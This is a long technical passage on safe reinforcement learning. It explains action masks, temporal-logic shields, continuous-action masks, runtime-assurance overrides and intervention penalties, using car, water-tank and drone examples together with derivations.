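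A mask that only rules out physically impossible actions does not improve safety. A car 20 m from a wall can still accelerate at +2 m/s², so the mask would permit that action. A mask guarantees safety only if someone has verified that every action it permits keeps the system in the recoverable set.

Some masks encode advice. *CAMEL* (2025) uses a large language model to write a rule that suggests an action in each state, and restricts the learner to a range around that suggestion. Because the language model may be wrong, the method applies the mask only part of the time so that the learner can also explore outside the range. This is a sensible way to speed up learning, but it doesn't verify that any action is safe.

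Other masks are learned by experiment, which is useful when actions are slow to check. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy give the example of building design, where each action refines the plan and only a long simulation can show whether the result is feasible. In their model, each attempt reveals a score that is positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. The score is a linear function of $d$ known features, so each informative attempt narrows down the possible masks. At any point, the learner can sort actions into certified valid, certified invalid and uncertified.

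Their first algorithm assumes the most favourable mask consistent with its observations, so it tries uncertified actions. It attempts an invalid action at most $d$ times. That is a good result if each mistake only wastes a simulation, but a safety mask has to forbid uncertified actions because a single mistake could wreck a car.

### Shields from temporal logic

Some safety requirements concern sequences of actions, so checking the current physical state is not enough. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. It flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and not at all when the valve is closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

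Temporal logic can express all of this precisely. It extends ordinary logic with operators such as $G$ ("always") and $X$ ("at the next step"). With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big).$$

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

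Alshiekh and colleagues turn such a specification into a *shield* automatically:

1. They translate the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. It keeps track of matters such as how long the valve has been open.
2. They write a second automaton that describes roughly how the environment can behave. For the tank, it records how the water level can change.
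3. They combine the two into a game. At each step the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. They compute the states from which the controller can always avoid a violation, whatever the environment does. This is the recoverable set for the game.
5. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to another state in this set.

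The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Because the permitted actions depend on the valve's recent history as well as the water level, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner can take the shield's internal state as an input.

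A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, which makes it an action mask. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, which makes it a form of runtime assurance. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) notes that the two are constructed in almost the same way, since a post-posed shield returns one of the actions on the preemptive shield's list, preferably the learner's own. The post-posed version also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained. A policy can rank several actions in advance, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

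Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model of the environment. Every action the shield blocks could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A rougher model allows more such environments, so its shield blocks more actions. The safety guarantee also fails if the environment does something the model excludes. The game counts that case as a win for the controller, because no shield could be designed to handle it. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked as designed.

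The amount of work the construction takes depends on the specification and the rough model, and Alshiekh and colleagues stress that details irrelevant to safety can be left out. Even so, Krasowski and colleagues consider the method practical only for small discrete state spaces, because the offline work grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Continuous actions

Most machines accept any value within a range, such as any brake pressure, so a program cannot check the actions one by one. It needs a description of the whole set of permitted actions and a way to keep the policy's output within that set.

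The simplest way is *interval rescaling*, which Krasowski and colleagues proposed in 2022. If an action can range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ and the permitted values run from $p_{\min}$ to $p_{\max}$, the executed action is

$$a' = p_{\min} + \frac{a - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\,(p_{\max} - p_{\min}).$$

When an action has several components, the formula applies to each separately. The permitted set must therefore be a box, with limits on each component that do not depend on the others. Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the full range, though the formula works without that condition.

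Boxes work poorly for some machines. A drone with two rotors climbs according to the sum of their thrusts and tilts according to the difference, so whether one thrust is safe depends on the other. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) reported that their program often could not find a suitable box for such a drone. They introduced three masks for more general shapes.

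**The ray mask** draws a line from the centre $c$ of the permitted set through the proposed action, and shrinks the action's distance from the centre:

$$a' = c + \frac{\rho_P(a)}{\rho_U(a)}\,(a - c).$$

Here $\rho_P(a)$ is the distance along that line from the centre to the edge of the permitted set, and $\rho_U(a)$ is the distance to the edge of the full range. Stolz and colleagues require the permitted set to be convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Its centre and edge must also be computable.

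*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes this condition to require only that the set be star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre to any point in the set stays inside it. When the exact centre is hard to find, one approximation is the midpoint of a line drawn across the set from a point on the boundary, at right angles to the boundary there. *X-Safe* (2026) uses a similar mask for robot arms, partly because projecting actions onto the boundary of a safe set often makes learning and operation unstable.

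The car shows how projection and these masks differ. Assume that its accelerations can range from −5 to +2 m/s² and that values from −5 to −2.5 are permitted:

| Proposed | Projection | Interval rescaling | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| −3 | −3 | −4.29 | −3.59 |
| 0 | −2.5 | −3.21 | −2.93 |
| +2 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Projection keeps the safe proposal of −3 but maps both unsafe proposals to −2.5, so a learner that often proposes unsafe actions will gather much of its experience at the edge of the permitted set. Rescaling and the ray mask map different proposals to different actions, but they also alter proposals that were already safe. Stolz and colleagues describe the ray mask as equivalent to interval rescaling when the permitted set is a box, but the table shows that this is not always true.

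**The generator mask** works with *zonotopes*, convex shapes built by adding up line segments. A zonotope consists of all the points

$$c + Gz, \qquad -1 \le z_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where each column of the matrix $G$ is one segment, or generator. Instead of proposing an action, the policy chooses the numbers $z_i$, and the formula converts them into a permitted action. For the two-rotor drone, Stolz and colleagues use three generators, so the policy outputs three numbers to set two thrusts. The permitted set must be a zonotope, and the number of generators has to be the same in every state because a network's output has a fixed size.

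These mappings keep the action inside the permitted set only if the policy's output is already within its own limits. PPO normally samples continuous actions from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so the program has to clip each sample before applying the mask.

**The distributional mask** is the closest relative of the discrete one. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the permitted set and scales up the rest:

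$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{P(s)} \pi(\tilde a \mid s)\, d\tilde a} \quad \text{for } a \in P(s).$$

If the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, about 10% of the draws fall between −5 and −2.5, so the mask multiplies the density there by ten. With several action components, the masked distribution can't be sampled directly, so Stolz and colleagues use a random walk that repeatedly picks a direction and jumps to a random permitted point along it. They take $N^3$ steps for $N$ components, or 216 for a robot with six. The permitted set must be bounded and convex, as it must be for the ray mask.

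All these methods need a program that finds the permitted set of actions in each state. Stolz and colleagues use an optimiser that makes a zonotope of actions as large as possible. Every action in the zonotope must keep the machine within its constraints until the next time step and bring it to a recoverable state at that step, whatever bounded disturbance occurs. They simplify the equations of motion and add the resulting error to the disturbance, which makes the problem convex and therefore quick to solve.

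However, requiring the mask to be convex can rule out safe actions. A car approaching an obstacle may be able to pass on the left or the right but not go straight on. Its safe steering angles then form two separate intervals, and any convex set that contains both also contains the angles between them, which lead to a collision. A safe convex mask can therefore include angles from only one of the intervals.

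### Why the masked gradient is valid

Q-learning can use a mask with small changes to its formulas. For methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, it is less obvious that masking is legitimate. These methods follow the *policy gradient*,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Each update makes an action more probable in proportion to the return $G_t$ that followed it. The formula assumes that $\pi_\theta$ chose the actions, and a mask seems to interfere with that choice from outside.

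Huang and Ontañón treat the mask as part of the policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of $\theta$. The policy gradient theorem requires only this differentiability, so it applies to the masked policy $\pi_m$.

The updates do differ from those of an unmasked policy. Suppose the car chooses −3 and receives a return of 1. The gradients for the four scores, in the order −5, −3, 0, +2, are:

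- with the mask: −0.27, +0.27, 0, 0
- without the mask: −0.03, +0.91, −0.24, −0.64

The mask makes the gradient for forbidden actions exactly zero. An easy mistake is to sample actions from the masked probabilities but compute the update from the unmasked ones. Huang and Ontañón call this *naive masking* and found that it made the policy change far more between updates. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each recorded action, so it must apply the same mask when computing both.

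Stolz and colleagues extended the argument to continuous actions in 2024. With the ray mask, the program can compute the gradient from the original proposal as if there were no mask, because the mapping changes the probability density by a factor that does not depend on $\theta$. With the distributional mask, the integral in the denominator depends on $\theta$ and its gradient is too hard to compute, so they treat the integral as a constant, which biases the updates.

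### Why training without a mask can fail

Huang and Ontañón's result means that masking does not corrupt the gradient, but the result does not explain why penalising invalid actions instead of masking them often works much worse. Reboul and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing two signals. An action's validity is fixed, so one attempt can settle it, but a penalty combines this information with a noisy reward that the learner has to average over many attempts.

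*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause. In its example, a game character is in a corridor with a staircase at the far end, and the action "descend" works only on the staircase. At first all actions are equally likely, so the character sometimes tries "descend" in the corridor, where it does nothing. Each update makes "descend" less likely there. But the network uses the same parameters for every state, so "descend" also becomes less likely on the staircase before the character gets there. When the character does reach the staircase, it rarely tries "descend".

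Their theorem covers policies whose scores are linear in a set of features, $\ell_a(s) = \psi(s)^\top w_a$. In a neural network, $\psi(s)$ corresponds to the output of the last hidden layer. Let $a$ be an action that is invalid in every state visited so far, and let $s^*$ be an unvisited state where it is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

1. **Invalid actions are worse.** In every visited state, the Q value of $a$ is lower than that of the best valid action by some positive margin.
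2. **The features overlap.** The features of $s^*$ point in broadly the same direction as those of the visited states:

$$\psi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[c(s)\,\psi(s)\big] > 0, \qquad c(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|Q(s,a) - V(s)\big|.$$

The weight $c(s)$ measures how strongly an update in state $s$ pushes the action's score down. By the first condition, every such push is downward. By the second, the score at $s^*$ falls too, by an amount $k_t$ equal to the learning rate times the left-hand side above. Let $K_T$ be the total fall over $T$ updates. If all actions start out equally likely, then

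$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

The last step of the proof puts a lower bound on the denominator of the softmax, which is the sum of the exponentials of the scores. Policy gradient updates change the scores by amounts that add up to zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum therefore never falls below its starting value, which is $n$ if all scores start at zero. So the probability is at most $e^{-K_T}/n$. With 43 actions and $K_T = 5$, the character would try "descend" less than once in 6,000 steps on the staircase.

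Zabounidis and colleagues say the suppression grows exponentially with training steps, but this is a stronger claim than the formula supports. The bound is exponential in $K_T$, but each $k_t$ contains the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the pushes weaken as the action becomes rare. In a simple case where every state has the same features and the action is always equally bad, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates. This slower decline is still enough to do harm. In the game Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

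The theorem applies to actions that were invalid in every state the learner has visited, so it matters most for actions that are rarely valid but essential. Moving left or right is valid in most states and is hardly affected. The same mechanism could make a car that had trained only in tight spaces, with a penalty for unsafe acceleration, reluctant to accelerate on an open road.

A common remedy for policies that stop exploring is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus to the training objective for keeping the choice of action random. With a coefficient $\omega$ for the bonus and a largest single-step reward $r_{\max}$, Zabounidis and colleagues derive a floor under the suppressed probability:

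$$\pi_\infty(a \mid s^*) \ge \exp\left(-\frac{r_{\max}}{\omega(1-\gamma)}\right).$$

In practice this floor is too low to offer any protection. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and the settings Huang and Ontañón used, $\omega = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor is $e^{-10{,}000}$. A coefficient a hundred times larger would raise it only to $e^{-100}$. The derivation also assumes that the bonus applies at $s^*$, but training applies it only in states the learner visits. Any protection before the first visit to $s^*$ would therefore have to come through the shared parameters.

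The true probability may settle well above the floor. A larger bonus helps keep rare actions in use, but it does so by making the learner spend more time on useless ones. A mask avoids this trade-off because it gives invalid actions zero probability, and training does not push them down.

### A learned substitute for the mask

A mask that is available in a simulator may be missing after deployment. The simulator's code can look up exactly whether a door is within reach, while a real robot has only its sensors. A policy trained with a mask performs badly without it because the mask always removed invalid actions during training, so the network never had to learn to distinguish states where an action is valid from those where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the network's features for the two kinds of state remained highly correlated, and that their masked policies failed almost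 completely when the exact mask was no longer available.

Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask. They add a small output for each action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state. During training, the exact mask still restricts the policy, and it also supplies the correct answers for the predictor. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{validity}},$$

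where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task. The predictor and the policy share most of the network, so learning to predict validity also gives the policy features that distinguish a staircase from a corridor. After training, the program permits every action whose predicted probability of being valid is above 0.5.

Most predictions are easy, because only a few actions are valid in any state and the rest are obviously not. A standard correction, *focal loss*, gives easy cases less weight. With an exponent of 2, a case that the predictor already gets right with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.0001, and one at 50% has a weight of 0.25. But focal loss treats all actions as equally important. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also weight each action by how much a wrong prediction would change the policy's behaviour:

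$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big|\log \pi_{\text{exact}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{predicted}}(a \mid s)\big|.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{exact}}$ and $\pi_{\text{predicted}}$ are the policies under the exact and predicted masks. A mistake in the predicted mask gets little weight if it affects an action the policy would almost never choose, and a lot if it removes the policy's most probable action. The calculation gives forbidden actions a score of −20 instead of minus infinity to keep the logarithms finite.

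With this weighting, policies that used predicted masks performed about as well as policies trained without any mask. The method needs exact validity labels during training, and Zabounidis and colleagues tested it only on games with discrete actions and symbolic observations.

In a game, a wrong prediction loses at most some points. On a physical machine, it may reduce performance if it wrongly forbids an action, or cause an accident if it wrongly permits one. The predictors were about 99% accurate. If that figure applies to each action separately, a state with 43 actions would have at least one wrong label about a third of the time. The predictions can help a policy choose sensibly when no exact mask exists, but they do not guarantee that an action is safe, so a safety-critical system would still need a verified monitor to check the chosen action.

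## What the learner is told when its action is overridden

During training under runtime assurance, the machine sometimes executes a different action from the one the policy proposes. For the car 20 m from a wall at 13 m/s, the policy proposes +2 m/s² and projection replaces it with −2.5 m/s². The reward and the new state result from braking. The training program can store them with the proposed action, the executed action, or both, and it can also subtract a penalty from the reward. The RTA layer keeps the car safe whichever record the program stores, but the record affects what the policy learns.

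### Four records of the same step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possible records. Write $r$ for the reward that followed the executed action and $p$ for an *intervention penalty*, an amount subtracted from the reward when an override occurs. For the car, the records are:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 | $r$ |
| Proposed action with penalty | +2 | $r - p$ |
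| Executed action | −2.5 | $r$ |
| Both | +2 and −2.5, as separate entries | $r - p$ and $r$ |

All four contain the state the car actually reached. None contains the result of accelerating, because the car never did so. (The Neural Simplex Architecture described earlier fills this gap by simulating each rejected proposal for one step.)

On-policy algorithms need the proposed action. Hamilton and colleagues list what PPO stores at each step, including the log-probability of the action the policy chose. The list has no corresponding entry for the executed action. If the car's policy draws accelerations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, projection turns about 89% of the draws into exactly −2.5, and the policy's probability density at −2.5 does not reflect this concentration.

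This error can be serious. Suppose every action in this state earns the same positive return, so there is nothing to learn. The policy gradient updates cancel out on average if the program records proposals, but almost all of them pull the mean towards −2.5 if it records executed actions. With a negative return, they would push the mean away from −2.5, towards harder acceleration. Most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the expected return, which reduces this error but does not generally remove it.

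Off-policy algorithms can use either action. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, suggest treating the safety layer as an expert whose corrections the learner can learn from. The executed-action record then accurately shows what braking at 2.5 does, but it contains nothing about +2, so the learner's Q value for +2 is a guess that experience never corrects. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, point out that a learner trained on executed actions must also project the next action, because the update rule uses that action's value. Otherwise the learner relies on Q values for actions that never appear in its data, which is the same mistake as leaving the mask out of a Q-learning update.

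Storing both entries would give the rejected proposal a low value while keeping the accurate account of the executed action, but this seems to be rare in practice. In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, the table of general-purpose methods lists 13 override methods that train with one of the four records. Six store the proposed action with a penalty, five store the proposed action alone, two store the executed action, and none store both entries.

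A training program may also need different records for different purposes. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a policy with an off-policy method while also learning a model of the machine. They put the proposed action and a penalised reward in the policy's data, but the executed action and the original reward in the model's data, because the model has to predict how the machine responds to the action it received.

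### Action aliasing and the flat critic

Recording the proposed action without a penalty also has a drawback. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor (the policy) and a *critic*, which estimates the value of states or actions. These estimates determine how the actor changes. If the car's policy proposes −1, 0 or +2, projection executes −2.5 every time, so all three proposals have the same consequences and give the critic no basis for ranking them.

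Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing* and prove exactly which actions it affects. Let $C(s)$ be the set of certified actions, assumed convex, and let $b$ be a point on its boundary. The *normal cone* at $b$ contains the directions that lead straight out of the set:

$$N(b) = \{\, n : n \cdot (c - b) \le 0 \text{ for every } c \in C(s) \,\}.$$

Their lemma states that projection sends every unsafe proposal of the form $b + \zeta n$, with $n$ in this cone and $\zeta > 0$, to $b$. To see why, expand the squared distance from the proposal to any certified action $c$:

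$$\|c - b - \zeta n\|^2 = \|c-b\|^2 - 2\zeta\, n\cdot(c-b) + \zeta^2\|n\|^2 \;\ge\; \zeta^2\|n\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is the squared distance to $b$, so no certified action is closer. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and both depend only on the executed action, it follows that

$$Q(s, b + \zeta n) = Q(s, b) \quad \text{for every } \zeta > 0.$$

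In other words, the critic is flat in the directions that lead away from the certified set.

When an action has several components, the learner loses only part of its information. Suppose a drone's two thrusts may not add up to more than 10. Projection sends the proposals (7, 5), (8, 6) and (9, 7) all to (6, 4), so the learner cannot tell that it should reduce both thrusts. It can still learn whether to move thrust from one rotor to the other, because that changes the executed action. At a corner of the certified set, the learner may be unable to learn even this. If the first thrust also may not exceed 6, projection sends a wedge of proposals, including (8, 5), to (6, 4).

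The same reasoning applies more strongly to switchover. The backup's action depends only on the state, so among rejected proposals Q doesn't change in any direction. The executed action also jumps at the boundary. The car executes a proposal of −2.5 unchanged, while a proposal of −2.4 leads to full braking at −5.

A flat critic does the most harm to a *deterministic policy*, which outputs a single action and improves it by following the critic's slope. If the car's policy proposes +2 and the best action is −4, the slope at +2 is zero, so the policy does not change. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated drone in one fixed state, where the best action lies inside the certified set. After 50 updates, a policy with a safeguarded critic was still proposing unsafe actions, and even their projections fell short of the best action.

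Stochastic policies get more information, provided that some of their sampled actions are certified. For example, about 11% of the car's proposals are at or below −2.5 if they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, but practically none are if the mean is +2 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

In practice, critics are only approximately flat, because a neural network smooths over the boundary between certified and rejected actions. Markgraf and colleagues note that this may help, since a slight slope can lead the policy back towards the certified set. The slope is an approximation error, though, so this benefit should become less common as the critic gets more accurate.

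Aliasing matters even when the best action is on the boundary. If −2.5 is best for the car, a policy that always proposes +2 earns the same return as one that proposes −2.5, but the first policy would hit the wall without the RTA layer. An unpenalised reward does not discourage this *dependence*, in which a policy performs well or safely only while its safety layer is active.

### Safeguard in the environment or in the policy

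In the setup described so far, the RTA layer is part of the learner's environment. The learner proposes an action and observes the result, but it isn't told whether the RTA layer overrode the action. This setup works with any learning algorithm without modification.

The alternative is to make projection the last layer of the policy network. Write $e(s,a)$ for the action that the machine executes when the policy proposes $a$. The critic then sees only executed actions, and a deterministic policy updates its parameters by the chain rule:

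$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a e(s,a)\; \nabla_{e} Q(s,e)\big].$$

The middle factor measures how the executed action changes when the proposal changes. In principle this gives the learner exact knowledge of the safeguard. But the factor has the same blind spot. For a flat boundary with unit normal $n$, it equals $I - nn^\top$, which for the drone's limit on total thrust is

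$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the update direction from the critic is (−1, −1), which lowers both thrusts by the same amount. Multiplying by this matrix gives (0, 0), so the update disappears. The multiplication leaves a direction of (1, −1), which moves thrust from one rotor to the other, unchanged. For the car, which has only one action component, the factor is zero whenever projection changes the action. It is also zero under switchover, since the backup's action does not depend on the proposal.

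Both placements suffer from aliasing, but at different points in the calculation. When the safeguard is in the environment, the problem depends on how closely the critic approximates the true flat function, but when it is in the policy, the information is lost regardless of the critic's accuracy. Placing the safeguard in the policy also takes more computation, because each update requires differentiating an optimisation problem.

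Projection can be treated as part of the policy or as part of the machine. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements have the same optimal value function. The best achievable return is the same because, in both, the policy proposes an action, projection adjusts it and the machine responds.

For some stochastic methods, even the individual updates are identical. These methods use a critic that estimates only $V(s)$, and measure how much better an action turned out than expected with the *generalised advantage estimate*:

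$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \big(r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the estimate relies on observed rewards. The formula contains rewards and states but no actions. In both placements, the update multiplies this number by the gradient of the log-probability of the *proposed* action, so the choice of placement makes no difference. The proof covers basic actor-critic methods. Markgraf and colleagues leave out PPO because its modifications would need a longer derivation, although its usual advantage estimate has this same form.

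### Forms and sizes of penalties

With the safeguard in the environment, the usual remedy for a flat critic is an intervention penalty. Let $\delta = \|a_\pi - a_{\text{exec}}\|$ be the size of the correction. The most common form that depends on size is

$$r' = r - w\,\delta^2,$$

where $w$ is a weight. If the car's policy proposes +2, the correction is 4.5 and the penalty is $20.25w$. The penalty falls by $9w$ for each unit by which the proposal moves towards braking, so the critic now has a slope in the direction where it was flat. Because the critic estimates all future rewards, it also learns that some actions lead to states with more overrides later.

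A constant penalty, by contrast, lowers the value of every rejected proposal by the same amount, so the critic's value estimate drops sharply at the boundary but is still flat beyond it. A policy that samples actions on both sides of the boundary can detect the drop, but a deterministic policy whose actions are far beyond the boundary gets no gradient from the penalty.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a more elaborate penalty to train robots that should eventually work without a safety filter. Their filter enforces the condition $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$ from the section on runtime assurance, with $\alpha$ now a constant, and they add this term to the reward:

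$$\min\big(\dot h(s,a_\pi) + \alpha h(s),\, 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

The first part is the amount by which the proposal misses the filter's condition. The rest is zero when there is no correction and never falls below −1, and Yang and colleagues say this bound prevents instability. But the bound does not apply to the first part, so the whole term can be arbitrarily negative. In their navigation task, where $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, the first part equals $-\delta$. With their setting of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a weight of 1, the penalties compare as follows:

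| Correction $\delta$ | Constant | Squared | Exponential part alone | Full CBF-RL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The exponential part barely changes once the correction exceeds 1, so on its own it would again leave the critic almost flat for badly wrong proposals. The unbounded part gives the critic a slope for those proposals.

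The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards. *CBF-RL* multiplies its penalty term by 100 in the navigation task, where a collision subtracts 1, reaching the goal adds 1, and moving towards the goal at full speed adds 20 per step. The penalty for a correction of 0.5 is therefore about 113 times the penalty for a collision. This difference is understandable because the filter is meant to prevent collisions during training, so the overrides have to supply most of the information about safety.

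In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it. They subtract 100 for every override and 1,000 if an episode ends in a constraint violation. The maximum reward per step is otherwise between 2.25 and 18, depending on how strongly they favour long intervals, so one override cancels the reward from about 6 to 44 of the best possible steps. Such large, rare penalties suit off-policy methods, which can replay them many times. PPO, which is on-policy, learned poorly in this setting.

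Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalise the squared correction with weights from 0.1 to 100, in a task where the largest reward per step is 1. Markgraf and colleagues try weights from 0.1 to 2. Eisele and colleagues subtract the unsquared correction with a weight of 1.

These weights are not directly comparable, because they depend on the units of the action. The car's correction of 4.5 m/s² is 20.25 when squared. If the program rescales accelerations so that −5 becomes −1 and +2 becomes +1, the same correction squared is about 1.65, so the penalty is about 12 times weaker at the same weight.

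A violation penalty is mainly useful without an RTA layer, because a working layer prevents the violations that would trigger it. Hamilton and colleagues include a violation penalty without RTA among their baselines. An intervention penalty warns the learner while the machine is still safe, and if the penalty grows with the size of the correction, it also indicates how far the proposed action was from an acceptable one.

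None of these reward penalties restores the lost information when the safeguard is part of the policy. The critic there sees only executed actions, and the update still passes through the factor that removes the outward direction. One solution is to add the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss, so that its gradient bypasses projection. However, this loss takes no account of later steps, and it becomes zero at the boundary, so it cannot lead the policy into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a *penalty critic*, a second network that estimates the total of future penalties from the proposed action:

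$$Q_{\text{pen}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, w\,\delta_{t+k}^2\Big].$$

Training updates the policy to improve the ordinary critic's value through projection and to reduce the penalty critic's value directly. In the paper's illustration, the penalty critic brought the policy into the interior of the certified set, while the simple loss left it on the boundary.

### Penalties under a mask

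Under a discrete mask, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is no override to penalise and it makes no difference which action is recorded.

Krasowski and colleagues found that published masking methods sometimes use penalties, but these relate to how much the mask has reduced the choice of actions, or to a separate safety term in the reward. For example, the car's mask at 20 m permits only 2.5 m/s² of the full 7 m/s² range, and a designer could subtract from the reward an amount proportional to the 64% removed. The car receives this penalty whatever it does next, so it can avoid the penalty only by staying out of such states. This would teach the car to keep its distance from walls, even where driving close to them is safe and faster.

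Continuous masks need more care because they may change safe actions too. The ray mask in the previous section turns a proposal of −3 into −3.59, although −3 was already certified. An intervention penalty based on the difference would punish a safe choice. Recording the executed action would also be wrong, because if the policy then learned to output −3.59, the mask would turn it into −3.71. Krasowski and colleagues warn of this inconsistency. Recording the policy's original output avoids it.

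### When a penalty leaves the best policy unchanged

An intervention penalty is meant to help learning, but it could also make the policy too cautious. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that the best policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, so the penalty should do no harm if the filter is active during training. Markgraf and colleagues say that a penalty changes the optimisation objective. A short derivation shows the extent to which each claim is right.

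Assume that the RTA layer's response depends only on the current state and proposal, and that the penalty is positive for every override and zero otherwise. Three further conditions are needed:

1. Certified actions pass untouched: if $a \in C(s)$, then $e(s,a) = a$.
2. The substitute is itself certified: $e(s,a) \in C(s)$ for every proposal $a$.
3. The policy can propose the substitute directly.

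Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy without penalties and $J_p(\pi)$ its return with them. Penalties only subtract, so $J_p(\pi) \le J(\pi)$.

Now take any policy $\pi$ and construct another, $\tilde\pi$, that directly proposes whatever the machine would have executed under $\pi$:

$$\tilde\pi(s) = e(s, \pi(s)).$$

Condition 3 makes this policy available. Condition 2 ensures that all its proposals are certified, and condition 1 ensures that they pass unchanged. $\tilde\pi$ therefore produces the same behaviour as $\pi$ without triggering any overrides, so $J_p(\tilde\pi) = J(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi)$.

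Let $\pi^*$ be a best policy without penalties. For every policy $\pi$,

$$J_p(\pi) \le J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) = J_p(\tilde\pi^*).$$

Therefore $\tilde\pi^*$ is also optimal with penalties, and its return is the same. This holds for constant, squared and exponential penalties of any size.

The penalty changes which policies are tied for best. Without it, a car that always proposes +2 and relies on projection can do as well as one that proposes −2.5. The penalty strictly lowers the return of any policy that has a positive chance of an override, so such a policy can no longer be optimal. The penalty therefore changes the value of many policies, as Markgraf and colleagues say, but not the best achievable return.

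If a condition fails, the size of the penalty starts to matter. Suppose the policy can choose only −3, 0 or +2 m/s², while the backup brakes at −5. In states where only −5 is safe enough, the policy cannot propose the substitute, so condition 3 fails. The policy is penalized there whatever it proposes, so a large penalty makes it worth avoiding such states even if the journey takes longer.

### Exploration noise and latched switches

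Exploration noise also violates condition 3. A policy that samples from a normal distribution cannot reliably propose exactly −2.5, because some samples always fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single step. Suppose that each additional 1 m/s² of braking costs the car 1 unit of reward, so that −2.5 is the best certified action. The policy's samples have a standard deviation of 0.5, and projection corrects those above −2.5. For a constant penalty $p$, the best mean is $-2.5 - 0.5z$, where $z$ solves

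$$\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)} = \frac{0.5}{p},$$

with $\phi$ the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. A similar calculation works for squared penalties:

| Penalty | Best mean (m/s²) | Proposals overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything far above −2.5 | Nearly all |
| Constant, 1 | −2.76 | 30% |
| Constant, 10 | −3.52 | 2% |
| Squared, weight 1 | −2.45 | 54% |
| Squared, weight 10 | −3.00 | 16% |

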